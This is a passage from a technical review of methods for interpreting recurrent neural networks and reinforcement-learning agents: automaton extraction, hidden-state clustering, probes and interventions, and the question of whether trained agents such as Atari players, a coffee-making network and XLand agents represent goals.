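The network can't answer an equivalence query directly, so Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed machine with a rough partition of the hidden states. The partition starts as a single region. When two strings w_1 and w_2 lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed machine, the algorithm looks for an ending s such that the machine accepts one of w_1 s and w_2 s and rejects the other. It then runs the network on both extended strings. If the network's output differs from the machine's on either one, that string goes back to L* as a counterexample. If the outputs match on both, the region contains hidden states from which the same ending leads to different outputs, so the algorithm splits the region in two.

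Every state in the finished machine is therefore backed by strings that the network treats differently, which is close to the definition Kolen insisted on. K-means doesn't guarantee this. Comparing the networks with the extracted machines also turned up strings that some networks got wrong, even though those networks had classified all their training and test strings correctly.

The process may not finish, and for some networks the machine grew to more than 30,000 states. In such cases, Weiss and colleagues stopped the process at a time or size limit and kept the last proposed machine. Even if the machine and the partition agree, both may still differ from the network.

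L* also needs a finite alphabet, whereas an agent in a video game receives images. It chooses its own test strings too, and these may be sequences of observations that could never occur in the agent's environment. But we can still use the idea of a distinguishing ending. To find out whether an agent is in the same state after a green light as after a red one, we can give it the same observations after each light and see whether its actions ever differ.

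### Machines from game-playing agents

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extracted Moore machines from Atari-playing agents whose GRUs had 32 hidden units. They used an autoencoder instead of k-means. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Each unit in that layer could only take the value −1, 0 or 1, so the layer turned each hidden state into a discrete code. They trained one autoencoder on hidden states and another on the features the agent computes from each image.

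They then inserted both autoencoders into the agent, so that it carried over from one step to the next only what could be reconstructed from the code. If the agent still plays well, it doesn't need the detail that the codes leave out to achieve its score.

Where the score fell, the researchers retrained the agent to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they recorded which codes occurred and the transitions between them, built a machine from these, and minimized it. In artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine, they recovered it in 11 of 12 cases.

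The table shows their results for six Atari games, with ranges across four sizes of autoencoder.

| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States before minimization | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
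| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The machines for the last two games are poor guides to the original agents. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to between 25 and 85 when the researchers inserted the autoencoders, and retraining restored only about half of the original score. The original agent pressed the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the machine never did. The autoencoders had reproduced such rare moments badly, and they could do the same with a change of goal if it is just as rare.

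### What the states meant

In Pong, the smallest machine had three states, one for each action, and the latest observation alone determined the next state. Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent didn't use its memory. In Freeway, the machine had only one state, which meant "go up". The Bowling machine played a fixed opening sequence of actions and then repeated a loop, regardless of what was on the screen. The researchers did not try to interpret the states for the other three games.

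*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) found that minimization had made such machines harder to understand. Minimization merges states whenever this preserves the machine's behaviour, even if the states come from quite different situations. For one state of a minimized Pong machine, the paper shows four game frames that have little in common to a human eye.

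They therefore went back to the large machines and simplified only the drawings. Where one state always led to the next, they replaced the chain with a single arrow. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. A Bowling machine with 630 states had only five decision points. In a Pong machine with 384 states, they focused on one decision point that the agent reached once per round and that had three possible continuations.

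To find out what determined the choice in Pong, they compared the images that led to different continuations and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the difference. The ball and the tips of the paddles mattered most. The ball started in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, so this result is not evidence that the agent was choosing its shot.

Danesh and colleagues then tested whether the choices at decision points affected the score. At each point, they removed the continuations one at a time, starting with the rarest, and sent the machine down the most common one instead. They kept a removal if the score didn't drop. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, including all 102 in one Space Invaders machine. The resulting machines played a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen.

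For Pong, one analysis describes an agent that needs no memory and the other an agent that needs no observations. These descriptions seem contradictory, but both fit because these versions of the games are deterministic. The same actions always lead to the same images, so an agent can tell the time from the image or predict the image from the time. A random delay at the start of each round would help distinguish the two. But when Danesh and colleagues tried versions of the games with randomness, different episodes produced mostly different states, and the machines were not easy to analyse. They could not tell whether their method was at fault or whether the agents really had stored many separate routines.

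Simple control tasks with random starting positions gave clearer results. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, removing unnecessary choices left four states and two decision points, and the machine still scored 500. One main state pushed left and the other right, and the machine switched between them mainly according to how fast the pole was falling. The machine for Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that has to swing up to a certain height, similarly alternated between turning its joint one way and the other. But in one machine for Lunar Lander, 184 of 195 decision points remained, and the researchers could not concisely describe what it did.

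The states that the two groups interpreted stood for the current action or a step in a fixed routine, not for a goal. Switching the CartPole machine between its two main states would change the direction of the push, but the machine would still be balancing the pole. The lack of goal states is unsurprising, since the rewarded outcome was the same in every episode. The Bowling routine is closer to a plan, but each state marks only a place in the routine, and the later actions follow from the rules for moving between states.

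In the key-and-door task with the green or red light, a correct machine would need two copies of the route between the light and the point where the paths divide. The copies could contain the same observations and actions, but minimization could not merge them, because they end differently. Cleeremans and colleagues trained an SRN with 15 hidden units on a grammar with this structure. The last letter of each string depended on the first, and the letters in between followed the same rules in both cases. Even after training on 2.4 million letters, the network predicted both possible last letters about equally, whatever the first letter was.

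They then changed the training strings so that the first letter slightly affected which letters were likely in the middle. The network now predicted the last letter correctly in 66.9% of test strings and wrongly in 11.3%, and in the rest it favoured neither ending. The middle of the test strings gave no clue to the first letter, so the network must have retained information about it. Its accuracy still fell to chance when seven letters separated the first and last. An agent might likewise lose information about the light's colour if the colour makes no difference until the end of the route.

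If an agent does learn the task, a researcher could use codes like those of Koul and colleagues to test directly for a goal. The researcher could wait until the agent is halfway along the route after a green light, replace its code with the one for the same place after a red light, and see whether the agent now takes the key to the box.

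## Do clusters show goals in small trained agents?

Unlike the Atari agents, the robot in *Emergent Control and Planning in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Meeden, McGraw and Blank, 1993) had a goal that switched back and forth while it ran. The researchers plotted a trained network's hidden states to see how it handled the two goals.

### A toy car that seeks and avoids a light

The robot was a modified toy car in a two-by-four-foot box with a light in one corner. It had four touch sensors on its bumpers and two light sensors. One motor drove it forwards or backwards, and another steered the front wheels. An SRN controlled both motors. At each step it received the sensor readings and its previous motor commands, and its four outputs set the motors for the next step.

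Many different moves can be right in the same situation, so the researchers trained the network by reward and punishment. Each output S was the probability of setting one motor switch to 1 rather than 0. The program drew a setting O from these probabilities, the car moved, and the training rule turned the result into an error:

after a reward: O − S

after a punishment: (1 − O) − S

If an output of 0.7 set a switch to 1 and the car then hit a wall, the rule pushed that output towards 0. If the car moved freely, the rule pushed the output towards 1. The learning rate was three times as high for rewards as for punishments.

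A run of 5,000 steps took the real car about two and a half hours, so the researchers ran most of their experiments in a simulator, where a run took less than a minute. They added noise to the simulated car's position, heading and light readings. When they moved trained networks between the simulator and the car, the networks always did better in the car.

The first task rewarded the car for moving without touching the walls, and the most common solution was to go one step forward and one step back. In one comparison, networks with up to 50 units of memory did not do significantly better than a network with none. Meeden and colleagues attribute this to the motor commands, which were fed back as input and gave even the network without hidden-state memory some access to the past.

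The second task, "light as food", added a goal unit to the input. While the unit was positive, the network received a reward whenever the light readings rose. Once the readings reached a maximum, the unit turned negative, and the network received a reward whenever they fell. The unit turned positive again when the readings reached a minimum. The car still had to keep moving and avoid the walls. The researchers trained 20 networks, each with 20 memory units. Before training, such networks were punished on 90% of steps, and after 200,000 training steps the average was 23%.

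All 20 networks adopted the same two strategies. To seek the light, the car shuffled back and forth until it faced the light and then drove forward. To avoid the light, it backed away and then shuffled round until it faced the other way.

Meeden and colleagues applied PCA to a trained network's hidden states from 5,000 steps and plotted the second and third components. The states for seeking and avoiding light lay in different areas. The state alternated between two small regions while the car turned towards the light and between two larger ones while it turned away. The researchers attribute the difference in size to the task, because only a few positions give the maximum light reading and many give the minimum.

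### When the goal is an input

Labelling these regions "seek" and "avoid" would be correct but would tell a researcher little they didn't already know. The goal unit was active at every step, so it entered the hidden state through the term U x_t, just as the light readings did. Suppose the unit is 1 for seeking and −1 for avoiding, and u is the column of U that carries it into the hidden layer. Two otherwise identical steps then differ by 2u before the nonlinearity. This is also true in an untrained network, so the states could separate by goal before the car had learned to seek anything.

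Other inputs may also have contributed to the separation. In the run that Meeden and colleagues show, the car faced different ways and received different light readings in the two modes. Its moves may have differed too. The paper's text gives the same pair of moves for both turns (forward to the left and back to the right), but a diagram shows the mirror image for turning away. The networks also learned to reproduce their current sensor readings and motor commands on extra outputs, so training further encouraged the hidden state to hold the current observation.

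The goal unit meets the definition of a goal, since changing it redirects the car. But the car didn't have to remember its goal, because the input supplied it at every step. The hidden states would be more informative if the goal unit were active only at the moment of a switch. The network would then have to remember the goal, and a separation in the hidden states that lasted for many steps afterwards could not come directly from the input.

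Meeden and colleagues call the behaviour plan-like because the network linked abstract goals to sequences of actions, the sequences fit a simple hierarchy (seek the light by turning and then driving), and the car returned to its strategy after backing away from a wall. They add that the networks did not consistently anticipate punishment or look for the most efficient route. The plot supports the two-phase description, but it doesn't show that the state already represented the drive while the car was turning. The light-sensor readings alone could have triggered the end of the turn, in which case the network would have needed no plan.

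### A matched test for a goal

The key-and-door task is a better test because the light appears only on the first step, and the routes to the door (green) and the box (red) are the same until a fork.

The researcher first collects pairs of hidden states, one from a green trip and one from a red trip. Both states in a pair must have the same agent position, direction, observation, last action and number of steps since the light, because position and time would otherwise dominate the distances, as position did in the toy example. The researcher then compares the distance within each pair to the distance between states from two trips of the same colour with slightly different histories, such as a detour near the start. If green and red states are much further apart than two green states, and untrained networks do not show the same gap, training has given the network a memory that depends on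 the colour.

The next step is to swap the two hidden states and let both trips continue. If the surroundings, the observation and the weights match exactly, only the hidden state can differ, so an agent that receives the red state must behave as it would have on the red trip. The result of a complete swap is therefore known in advance, but the swap is still a useful check on the matching. If the green agent does not go to the box after receiving the red state, the researcher has failed to match something that matters.

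To learn what the difference represents, the researcher has to transfer less than the whole state. One way is to average the difference between red and green states over many places on the shared route,

d = average of (h_red − h_green)

and add d to the state of a green agent at a place that was not in the average. If the agent goes to the box, the same component has the same effect in different situations, as we would expect of a goal. If d works only at places that were in the average, the network may have stored two separate routes.

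Even then, the component could represent the colour of the light rather than the goal, and the agent would use that colour only at the fork. To tell these two possibilities apart, the researcher could train the agent with a second cue, such as a sound that also means "take the key to the box". The researcher could also block the usual way to the box to test whether the agent has stored a list of moves.

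| What d represents | After adding d at a new place | If the usual way is blocked | After the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The destination | goes to the box | looks for another way to the box | shares the component with red trips |
| The colour of the light | goes to the box | may look for another way | has a different component |
| A list of moves | may make the right moves in the wrong place | tries to continue the list | could go either way |

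In the first two rows, changing the component redirects the agent, so both describe goals in that sense. The rows differ in whether the network has combined two cues that call for the same outcome. The match need not be perfect, since Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that a trained network can keep traces of its path even when they no longer matter.

A swap could have a different result in the toy car. If we gave the network a hidden state from avoiding while the goal unit was set to "seek", the unit would still contribute the same amount at the next step. The car might make one wrong move and then resume seeking the light. If it kept avoiding the light, its memory would be strong enough to override the goal input. Meeden and colleagues did not try this swap.

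### A network that makes coffee and tea

Psychologists faced a similar question about people. Someone making coffee has to remember whether the sugar is already in. Many models of such routines used a hierarchy of units, in which a unit for making coffee activated units for adding sugar or milk, and these activated units for single actions. The higher units are called schemas. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2002; final version 2004), Botvinick and Plaut proposed that a recurrent network could carry out such routines without schemas.

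Their network had 50 hidden units. Its input described the object the agent was looking at and the one in its hand, using features such as "packet", "torn" or "brown liquid". It chose among 19 actions. Twelve did things such as pouring, and seven moved the agent's gaze to another object. A simulated kitchen updated the input after every action.

Making coffee took 37 steps and making tea took 20. The agent could take sugar from a packet or a bowl, and in coffee it could add the sugar before or after the cream, so there were four versions of coffee and two of tea. Botvinick and Plaut trained the network to produce the correct action at each step, without using reward. They also included 267 single-step examples of plausible actions with the objects in each situation. Training lasted 20,000 passes.

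In half of the training sequences, an extra input unit specified coffee or tea on the first step and was off afterward. After training, the network made no mistakes in 300 test runs. In the 100 runs without an instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times. These runs all started with the same input, and the network always took the action with the highest output, so only the hidden state, which started at random values, can have determined the drink.

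Botvinick and Plaut used multidimensional scaling to plot the hidden states. The states for stirring after adding coffee grounds and stirring after adding sugar were close together but not identical. The states for adding sugar from a packet formed almost the same path in the coffee and tea tasks, with a slight offset between the two. Botvinick and Plaut describe the states as "shaded" by the task, a term they take from Servan-Schreiber and colleagues.

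A cluster tree would probably show this memory only in its smallest branches, as with Elman's words, even though the network needed that memory to choose correctly after the last stir.

The offset between the two paths may also come from differences other than the goal. Sugar comes at step 5 in tea, and at step 11 in coffee when it precedes the cream. For the first two steps of the sugar routine, the agent is still holding a teabag in one case and a spoon in the other. The inputs are the same after that, but the states may differ because the network retains information about its recent actions. A memory of having used a teabag would explain the offset as well as a goal of making tea would.

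### Three customers and their sugar

Another of Botvinick and Plaut's simulations comes closer to the matched test. They retrained the network to play a waiter serving three regular customers, who take zero, one and two spoonfuls of sugar respectively. The unit identifying the customer was active only on the first step, and the hidden state always started from the same values.

For the rest of the first ten steps, while the agent adds the coffee grounds, the observations and actions are identical for all three customers. At step 11 the agent has to look for the sugar, or for the cream if the customer takes no sugar. The runs for one and two spoonfuls remain identical until step 21, when the agent either stirs or goes back to the sugar bowl. The trained network made no errors, so its hidden state must have kept these two orders distinct through 20 steps of identical actions.

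We can deduce, without running the experiment, that if two runs exchanged their complete hidden states at step 6, each customer would get the other's coffee. The hidden state therefore contains something that redirects the network's behaviour. This isn't a record of what is in the cup, because no cup contains sugar yet.

The plots show roughly similar paths for the three customers through every part of the task they share. Botvinick and Plaut regard this as a strength, since the network can reuse what the orders have in common. It also makes an unknown goal harder to discover, because the customer's order appears only as a small difference between the paths.

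The simulation also leaves open whether the network remembers an outcome (two spoonfuls in the cup), a label for the customer or a list of moves. Botvinick and Plaut did not transfer parts of the state between runs. They could have tested whether the network remembers an outcome by making the spoon come up empty after a scoop. A network working towards two spoonfuls should scoop again, while one following a list might pour from the empty spoon.

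### What happens when the states are disturbed

Botvinick and Plaut tested whether the small differences mattered by adding random noise to the hidden state after each action. With weak noise, the errors resembled the slips of distracted people. When it erred, the network usually carried out a whole routine correctly but at the wrong time, for instance by adding sugar twice or putting cream in tea, which it had never done in training. Most errors began at the transition between routines.

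To explain why the agent added sugar a second time, the researchers compared the noisy states with two sets of states from normal runs, one from adding cream before sugar and one from adding cream after sugar. In ten runs that ended in this error, the state should have resembled the cream-after-sugar set. On average, it drifted towards the cream-before-sugar set instead, and was closer to that set several steps before the agent reached for the sugar. The drift had no visible effect until the agent had to choose its next routine.

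The two sets were most alike in the middle of the cream routine and further apart at both ends. Noise at a single step therefore caused many errors if it came in the middle of a routine, and none in the test where it came near the end. Botvinick and Plaut predict that people will also make more mistakes at the next transition if something distracts them halfway through a routine. So the same memory can be easy to see in a tree or map at one step and hard to see a few steps later.

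They also changed the hidden state directly. At the end of the sugar routine, the agent is looking at a cup of brown liquid with a spoon in its hand, whichever drink it is making. When making tea it should put the spoon down, and when making coffee without cream so far, it should look at the cream carton. Botvinick and Plaut kept this input fixed and moved the state gradually from its tea value to its coffee value:

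h(α) = (1 − α) h_tea + α h_coffee

As α increased, the output for putting down the spoon fell and the output for looking at the carton rose, until the second overtook the first. The end points had to come out this way, because h_coffee with the same input is the normal coffee situation, so the informative part is the crossover. The state had to move further towards coffee before the action changed when the researchers trained the network on five times as much tea as coffee, and less far when they trained it on five times as much coffee as tea. This matches the network's errors under noise, since it put cream in tea more often when tea had been rarer in training.

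This intervention shows that the network uses the difference between the two states to choose its next action, but not that the difference represents the goal of making coffee. Once the agent looks at the carton, the carton becomes part of the input and can prompt the actions that follow.

Strong noise disrupted the routines themselves. At one high noise level, 77% of the errors were omissions, and the network increasingly just picked things up, put them down and looked around. Botvinick and Plaut compare this to action disorganization syndrome, in which people with brain damage can no longer carry out everyday tasks in order. Omissions also make up a larger share of patients' errors in more severe cases.

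### Are separate goal units needed?

Botvinick and Plaut conclude that behaviour can have a hierarchical structure without a matching hierarchy of units in the network. They point out that researchers usually build the structure of schema-unit models by hand, and that these models handle cases like the three customers poorly. If one unit stands for adding sugar, it's unclear how the amount can vary, and if there are three units, the model doesn't capture what the three routines share.

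Botvinick and Plaut apply the same argument to goals. In Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice's 2000 coffee-making model, goal nodes controlled how activation flowed from one level of schemas to the next. Botvinick and Plaut object that goals often depend on context, and that some routines, such as taking a walk, have no obvious goal. Their own network could still appear goal-directed, because it sipped until the cup was empty and treated the sugar packet and the sugar bowl as interchangeable.

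Neither example is strong evidence. In every training sequence the cup was empty after two sips, so a network that had only learned to sip twice would have done the same. A cup that held five sips would have been a better test. The training sequences also included both ways of adding sugar.

Botvinick and Plaut allow that people sometimes represent goals explicitly. They suggest modeling this by connecting the hidden layer to a new group of units for desired states, and they suggest that planning would probably require another component to predict the results of actions. The toy car already had roughly this kind of desired-state unit, but a fixed rule in the program switched it and the network only had to respond.

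In a detailed 2006 critique of Botvinick and Plaut's recurrent network model, Cooper and Shallice argued that flexible behaviour requires explicit goals that causally affect what the agent does. Botvinick and Plaut replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006) that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial features of the implementation for fundamental parts of the theory and had underestimated what recurrent networks as a class can compute. Cooper and Shallice rejected this defence in *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed* (2006) and raised concerns about several adjustments that Botvinick and Plaut had made to the implementation.

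A large enough recurrent network could imitate Cooper and Shallice's model, including its goal nodes, so showing that recurrent networks can behave flexibly would not show that they do so without explicit goals. To find out, we would have to examine a particular trained network.

The two sides also seem to disagree about both whether goals need their own units, provided by a designer, and whether anything in the system represents an outcome and controls behaviour because of it. A network could learn to represent an outcome along a single direction in its hidden state, spread over all 50 units. Botvinick and Plaut would then be right that goals don't need their own units, and Cooper and Shallice would be right about the causal role of goals.

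### Findings that could decide between them

The three customers offer a way to look for such a direction. At each step i of the coffee-grounds routine, we could subtract the hidden state for no sugar from the one for two spoonfuls:

d_i = h_i(two) − h_i(none)

If all these differences pointed in nearly the same direction, a single component would represent the order throughout the routine. Adding that component at any step should then change the amount of sugar, and it would behave much like a goal unit. If the directions changed from step to step, the network would still store the order, but without a single component that represents it, which is closer to what Botvinick and Plaut describe. A cluster tree could not distinguish these cases, because it uses only the distances between states, not the directions of the differences.

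The researchers could test whether goals cause the agent's behaviour by putting it in new situations. For example, they could add cream to the coffee themselves while the agent is busy with the sugar. Cream makes coffee visibly lighter, so an agent whose goal is coffee with cream should see that the cream is already there and skip the cream routine. An agent that relies on a memory of its own actions might add cream again.

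Another test is whether a network can combine familiar parts in a new way. The coffee-and-tea network could make tea and add cream, but it combined them only by mistake. If it had separate units for the two goals, we could activate both and expect tea with cream. A network that has learned only complete sequences would have no obvious way to make tea with cream on request, even though it can carry out every action involved.

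We could also make the agent's recent actions conflict with its instructions. Botvinick and Plaut cite William James's example of absent-minded people who go to their bedroom to change for dinner and end up in bed, because they normally go to sleep after undressing. To reproduce this, we could instruct the network to make tea and then force it through the steps for adding coffee grounds. If it then made coffee, its recent actions would have replaced the instruction. If it looked for a teabag instead, it would have kept the instruction separate from its record of past actions.

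Success on these tests would be stronger evidence than failure. A recurrent network that passed them without built-in goal units would show that such units are unnecessary, at least for these tasks. If Botvinick and Plaut's network failed, they could still reply that different training would have helped. Its training included only six complete sequences, none of which had someone else add the cream or a spoon come up empty.

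## What have hidden-state maps shown in deep reinforcement learning agents?

Botvinick and Plaut could compare their network's hidden states with a known list of steps because the network learned six fixed sequences. Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning often receive only images, learn from reward, and face a new layout in every episode. Between 2018 and 2024, several groups tried to interpret such agents by mapping their hidden states and checking what the agents were doing at nearby points on the map.

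### A cluster in a game of Doom

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) describes a program for exploring an agent's memory and applies it to an agent trained in ViZDoom, a research platform built on the video game Doom. The agent had to collect four items in a fixed order: green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere. Collecting an item out of order ended the episode. The walls, items and starting position changed every episode, and the agent saw only the 90 degrees in front of it. Its memory was a GRU with 128 units.

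This task is a promising place to look for goals, because the item the agent needs next changes three times in a successful episode.

The program displays the hidden states as a heat map with a row for each unit and a column for each step. A t-SNE map next to it has a dot for each step. A user can draw a loop around a group of dots and replay what the agent saw at those steps. Jaunet and colleagues recorded 20 episodes and gave three experts in deep reinforcement learning 35 minutes each to explore them. One of the experts had designed the agent.

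The third expert began with the t-SNE map and selected a cluster. Its states were consecutive, from the start of the episode until the green armour came into view. He interpreted the cluster as the agent's objective of collecting the first item.

The cluster could also reflect that it was early in the episode, that the green armour was out of view, or that the agent had collected nothing, since all three were true throughout that stretch. A hidden state often changes only a little from one step to the next, so t-SNE may draw consecutive steps as a clump whatever the agent is doing. The cluster also ended when the armour came into view, which counts against the expert's reading. The agent still had to walk over and pick the armour up, so a cluster that represented the objective of collecting it should have lasted until it did. "Searching for the green armour" fits better, but it is hard to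 distinguish from "no green armour in view".

Because the layouts vary, a map that combined several episodes could separate some of these explanations. If the cluster reflects elapsed time, it should end at about the same step whether the agent finds the armour at step 30 or step 300. If the armour comes into view and then disappears behind a wall before the agent reaches it, a state that reflects the observation should leave the cluster and come back, whereas a state that represents the objective should stay in one region until the pickup. Neither comparison would separate the objective from a record of having collected nothing, because the order of the items never changes. For that, the researchers would need something like the green or red light in the key-and-door task.

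The same expert also found a unit that was negative until the green armour came into view and positive afterwards. He thought it recorded whether the agent had seen that armour. But the unit started near zero in another episode, which began with no armour in view, whereas the first had begun with the red armour in view. After a third episode, he concluded that the unit responded to armour of either colour and also recorded whether the agent had collected the green armour.

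The first expert found two units that were active while the agent looked for the last item, and suggested that these units recorded the collection of the health pack. But they became active four steps before the agent collected it, so they may instead have reflected how close the agent was to the health pack.

The second expert noticed something more like a goal. In one episode, the agent came across the blue sphere before it had collected the red armour. The hidden state did not visibly change, and neither did a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that affect a network most. When the agent saw the sphere again after collecting the other three items, both changed, and so did its behaviour. We would expect this difference if the agent looked for one item at a time, which all three experts concluded it did. This was a single comparison, though, and the agent may have seen the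 sphere from a different distance or angle the second time.

Jaunet and colleagues present such insights as hypotheses that researchers would have to test by other means. They ran one intervention, using a larger memory of 512 units and a simpler game in which the agent had to collect health packs to survive. They kept the most active half of the units and set the rest to zero. The agent survived for 494 steps on average, compared with 504 with its full memory. Half of the units were therefore almost unnecessary in that game, but the intervention did not test the cluster or the units that the experts had named.

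### Segments of a route

*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) studied an agent navigating a maze to an invisible target, which was always in the same corner, at the end of a corridor. The agent could always reach the corridor by a long route, and in some episodes a shortcut was also open. In the other episodes, a pink wall blocked the shortcut. The agent's input was the distance and colour of the wall along each of 12 lines of sight, and its GRU had 64 units. Because the target never moved, the hidden states could show the agent's choice of route but not a change of goal.

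Liu and Borisyuk recorded 100 episodes, half with the shortcut open, reduced the hidden states to two dimensions with UMAP, and ran k-means on the map. In their example, with k set to 4, the clusters matched segments of the route. The clearest division was between the corridor and the rest of the maze. The clusters also often separated trips by the long way from those through the shortcut.

Clustering a UMAP map can reproduce the map's distortions, but their next measurement used all 64 dimensions. They took the states from before the agent entered the corridor and divided them into two sets according to the route that the agent went on to take. They then paired each state in the smaller set with a different state u_i or v_i from the other set, choosing the pairs that made the total distance as small as possible:

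W = (1 / (N D)) Σ_i ‖u_i − v_i‖

Here u_i and v_i are the two states in pair i, N is the number of pairs, and D is the largest distance between any two states. This separation score rose during training, and agents with higher scores used the shortcut more often.

Liu and Borisyuk use "planning", in quotation marks, to mean that the network's activity indicates which route the agent will take, not just where it is. They did not test whether the agent predicts and compares the consequences of each route, which Bush and colleagues require for planning. They also did not change the activity to see whether the agent would take the other route, though they suggest disabling particular units as future work.

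The two sets of states might differ simply because the agent had seen different things. A well-trained agent takes the shortcut when it is open and the long way when it is closed, and it can see the pink wall only when the shortcut is closed. Two controls tested this explanation. In the first, which used only episodes with an open shortcut, the score still rose with training. In the second, every agent had to repeat the recorded actions of one agent that used the shortcut about 60% of the time, so all the networks received the same observations. The score rose again, but the differences between agents with different training histories shrank or disappeared.

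The replay shows that changes in behaviour don't fully explain the rise in the score. But it also makes the separation harder to call a plan, because another agent's actions determined the route. A network could separate the two routes only if the observations and movements leading up to them already differed. An agent walking towards the gap usually faces a different way from one walking towards the long entrance, even at the same spot. A fair test would therefore match individual states for position and direction. Liu and Borisyuk did not do this, although the two sets covered similar positions.

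Some of the separation seems to have made little difference to performance. In agents that encountered an open shortcut in 80% of training episodes, the separation score kept rising after navigation stopped improving.

Liu and Borisyuk also used k-means to group individual units. They drew a heat map of each unit's activity across the maze, then sorted the heat maps from all agents and training stages into 12 clusters. Units that responded to the target's corner were most common at the start of training and became less common later, while units that responded near the long way's entrance became more common. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that an agent has less need to know its target's exact location once it has learned the routes. If so, a search for a representation of a fixed goal might succeed early in training and fail later, even though the agent has become better at reaching the goal.

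### Flags and rooms

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to take the other team's flag and carry it back to its own base. The agents learned from images, and almost every game used a new map. Each agent had two LSTMs, one updated at every step and the other only every few steps, and the researchers treated both LSTMs' activations as a single hidden state.

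In a t-SNE map of one capture-the-flag agent's hidden states, each point was coloured by a combination of the status of the flags, the agent's location, and whether it was waiting to return to play after an opponent had tagged it. Points of the same colour formed clusters. The map of an agent trained only against copies of itself was less clearly divided, especially by who had the flags.

These clusters may mostly reflect what the agent could see at that moment rather than its goals. The game displays the status of the flags on the screen, and on indoor maps the walls of each base have the team's colour. The clusters can look like goals because a player who has the opponents' flag should take it home.

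Jaderberg and colleagues then used 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had the flag, to test what the hidden state contained. They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. For each feature they trained a linear probe on 4.5 million game situations and tested it on separate episodes. The score was the probability that the probe would rank a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing would give 50%. The probe for whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% for the agent trained against copies of itself. They also ran the probes on an untrained network and at several stages of training. The agent learned about its own base first, and then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag.

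The questions about the future, such as whether the agent will soon be in the opponents' base, come closest to testing for a plan. But the agent acted 15 times a second, so even if each frame was one of its own steps, the 20 frames that count as "soon" would last only 1.3 seconds. An agent running towards the base from just outside will be there by then whether or not it has planned anything further, and a probe could predict this from its position and direction alone.

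The researchers also found single units that tracked particular facts. Early in training, after 45,000 games, the information that a teammate had the flag was spread over many units. By about 200,000 games, one unit was enough to detect it. A t-SNE map could easily miss a fact stored in a single unit.

Some of the labels on the t-SNE map sound like goals or tactics, including "home base defence" and "opponent base camping", which means waiting in the other team's base for its flag to reappear. These labels came from a separate analysis of behaviour, in which Jaderberg and colleagues described two-second stretches of play by features such as player locations and flag status, compressed the descriptions with a neural network, and sorted them into 32 clusters. They marked three of these behaviours on the map of hidden states. An agent that is "camping" may be waiting for the flag, or it may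 have a habit of staying in that room when the flag is missing. The researchers could have distinguished these possibilities by making the flag reappear elsewhere and giving the agent a chance to learn this during the game.

They impaired the agents' aim and reaction times to see how this affected winning. To interpret the hidden state, they relied on maps, probes and the responses of single units.

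### Recognizing a satisfied goal

Like the toy car, the agents in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) received their goal as an input. The AI company DeepMind trained them in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with a vast range of landscapes and games. A goal consisted of simple conditions, such as being near a certain object, and could include several alternative sets of conditions, called options. One module encoded the goal, an LSTM processed what the agent saw, and an attention module combined the two.

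Stooke and colleagues already knew the agent's goal, so they looked for information about its progress. They used a self-organizing map, also called a Kohonen network, which combines clustering with projection. The map is a grid of points, each with its own vector in activation space. For each activation vector in the data, the nearest point's vector moves slightly towards it, and the vectors of neighbouring points on the grid move less. Neighbouring points therefore come to represent similar activations. The researchers trained one map for each of the three modules, using 30,000 episodes of tasks that the agent had not seen in training.

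The maps used no labels, but the evaluation did. For each grid point, the researchers calculated the share of its activations that had a certain property. They predicted the property wherever this share was above a threshold, and measured

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of true cases identified + share of false cases identified)

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. They chose the threshold that gave the best result and counted a property as present if balanced accuracy was at least 0.8.

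Goal achievement and elapsed time both passed this test. The map separated states in which the goal was satisfied from those in which it was not, although the agent received no reward as an input and had to recognize success from what it saw. The outputs of the LSTM and the attention module showed whether it was early in the episode, but those of the module that encoded the goal did not.

The training partly explains this result. Stooke and colleagues had attached a classifier to the LSTM and trained it to predict whether the conditions relevant to the goal were true, which directly encouraged the LSTM to represent the information needed to recognize success. Timing may also have contributed. If the agent usually takes a while to reach its goal, states from early in an episode will rarely be successful ones, so a map that separates early states from late ones will also partly separate failure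 from success. Comparing only states from the same point in an episode would remove this effect.

A region for satisfied goals also doesn't identify what the agent's goal is. Two agents might have hidden states in that region, one because it is near a purple cube and the other because it is near a yellow one. The maps came closer to revealing a particular aim when the goal had several options. They showed the conditions that mattered for the agent's current success, but not the full set across all options. Stooke and colleagues infer that the agent attends mainly to the option it is pursuing. A linear probe might still have found the missing conditions.

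In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal input during an episode, which had never happened in training. Across 500 single-condition tasks, the agent scored almost the same as a copy whose memory they reset at the moment of the change. The new input was therefore enough to redirect the agent, even with memory left over from pursuing the old goal. The researchers measured only the scores, so the result does not link the change in behaviour to any region of the maps.

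The four studies compare as follows:

| | Doom | Maze with shortcut | Capture the flag | XLand |
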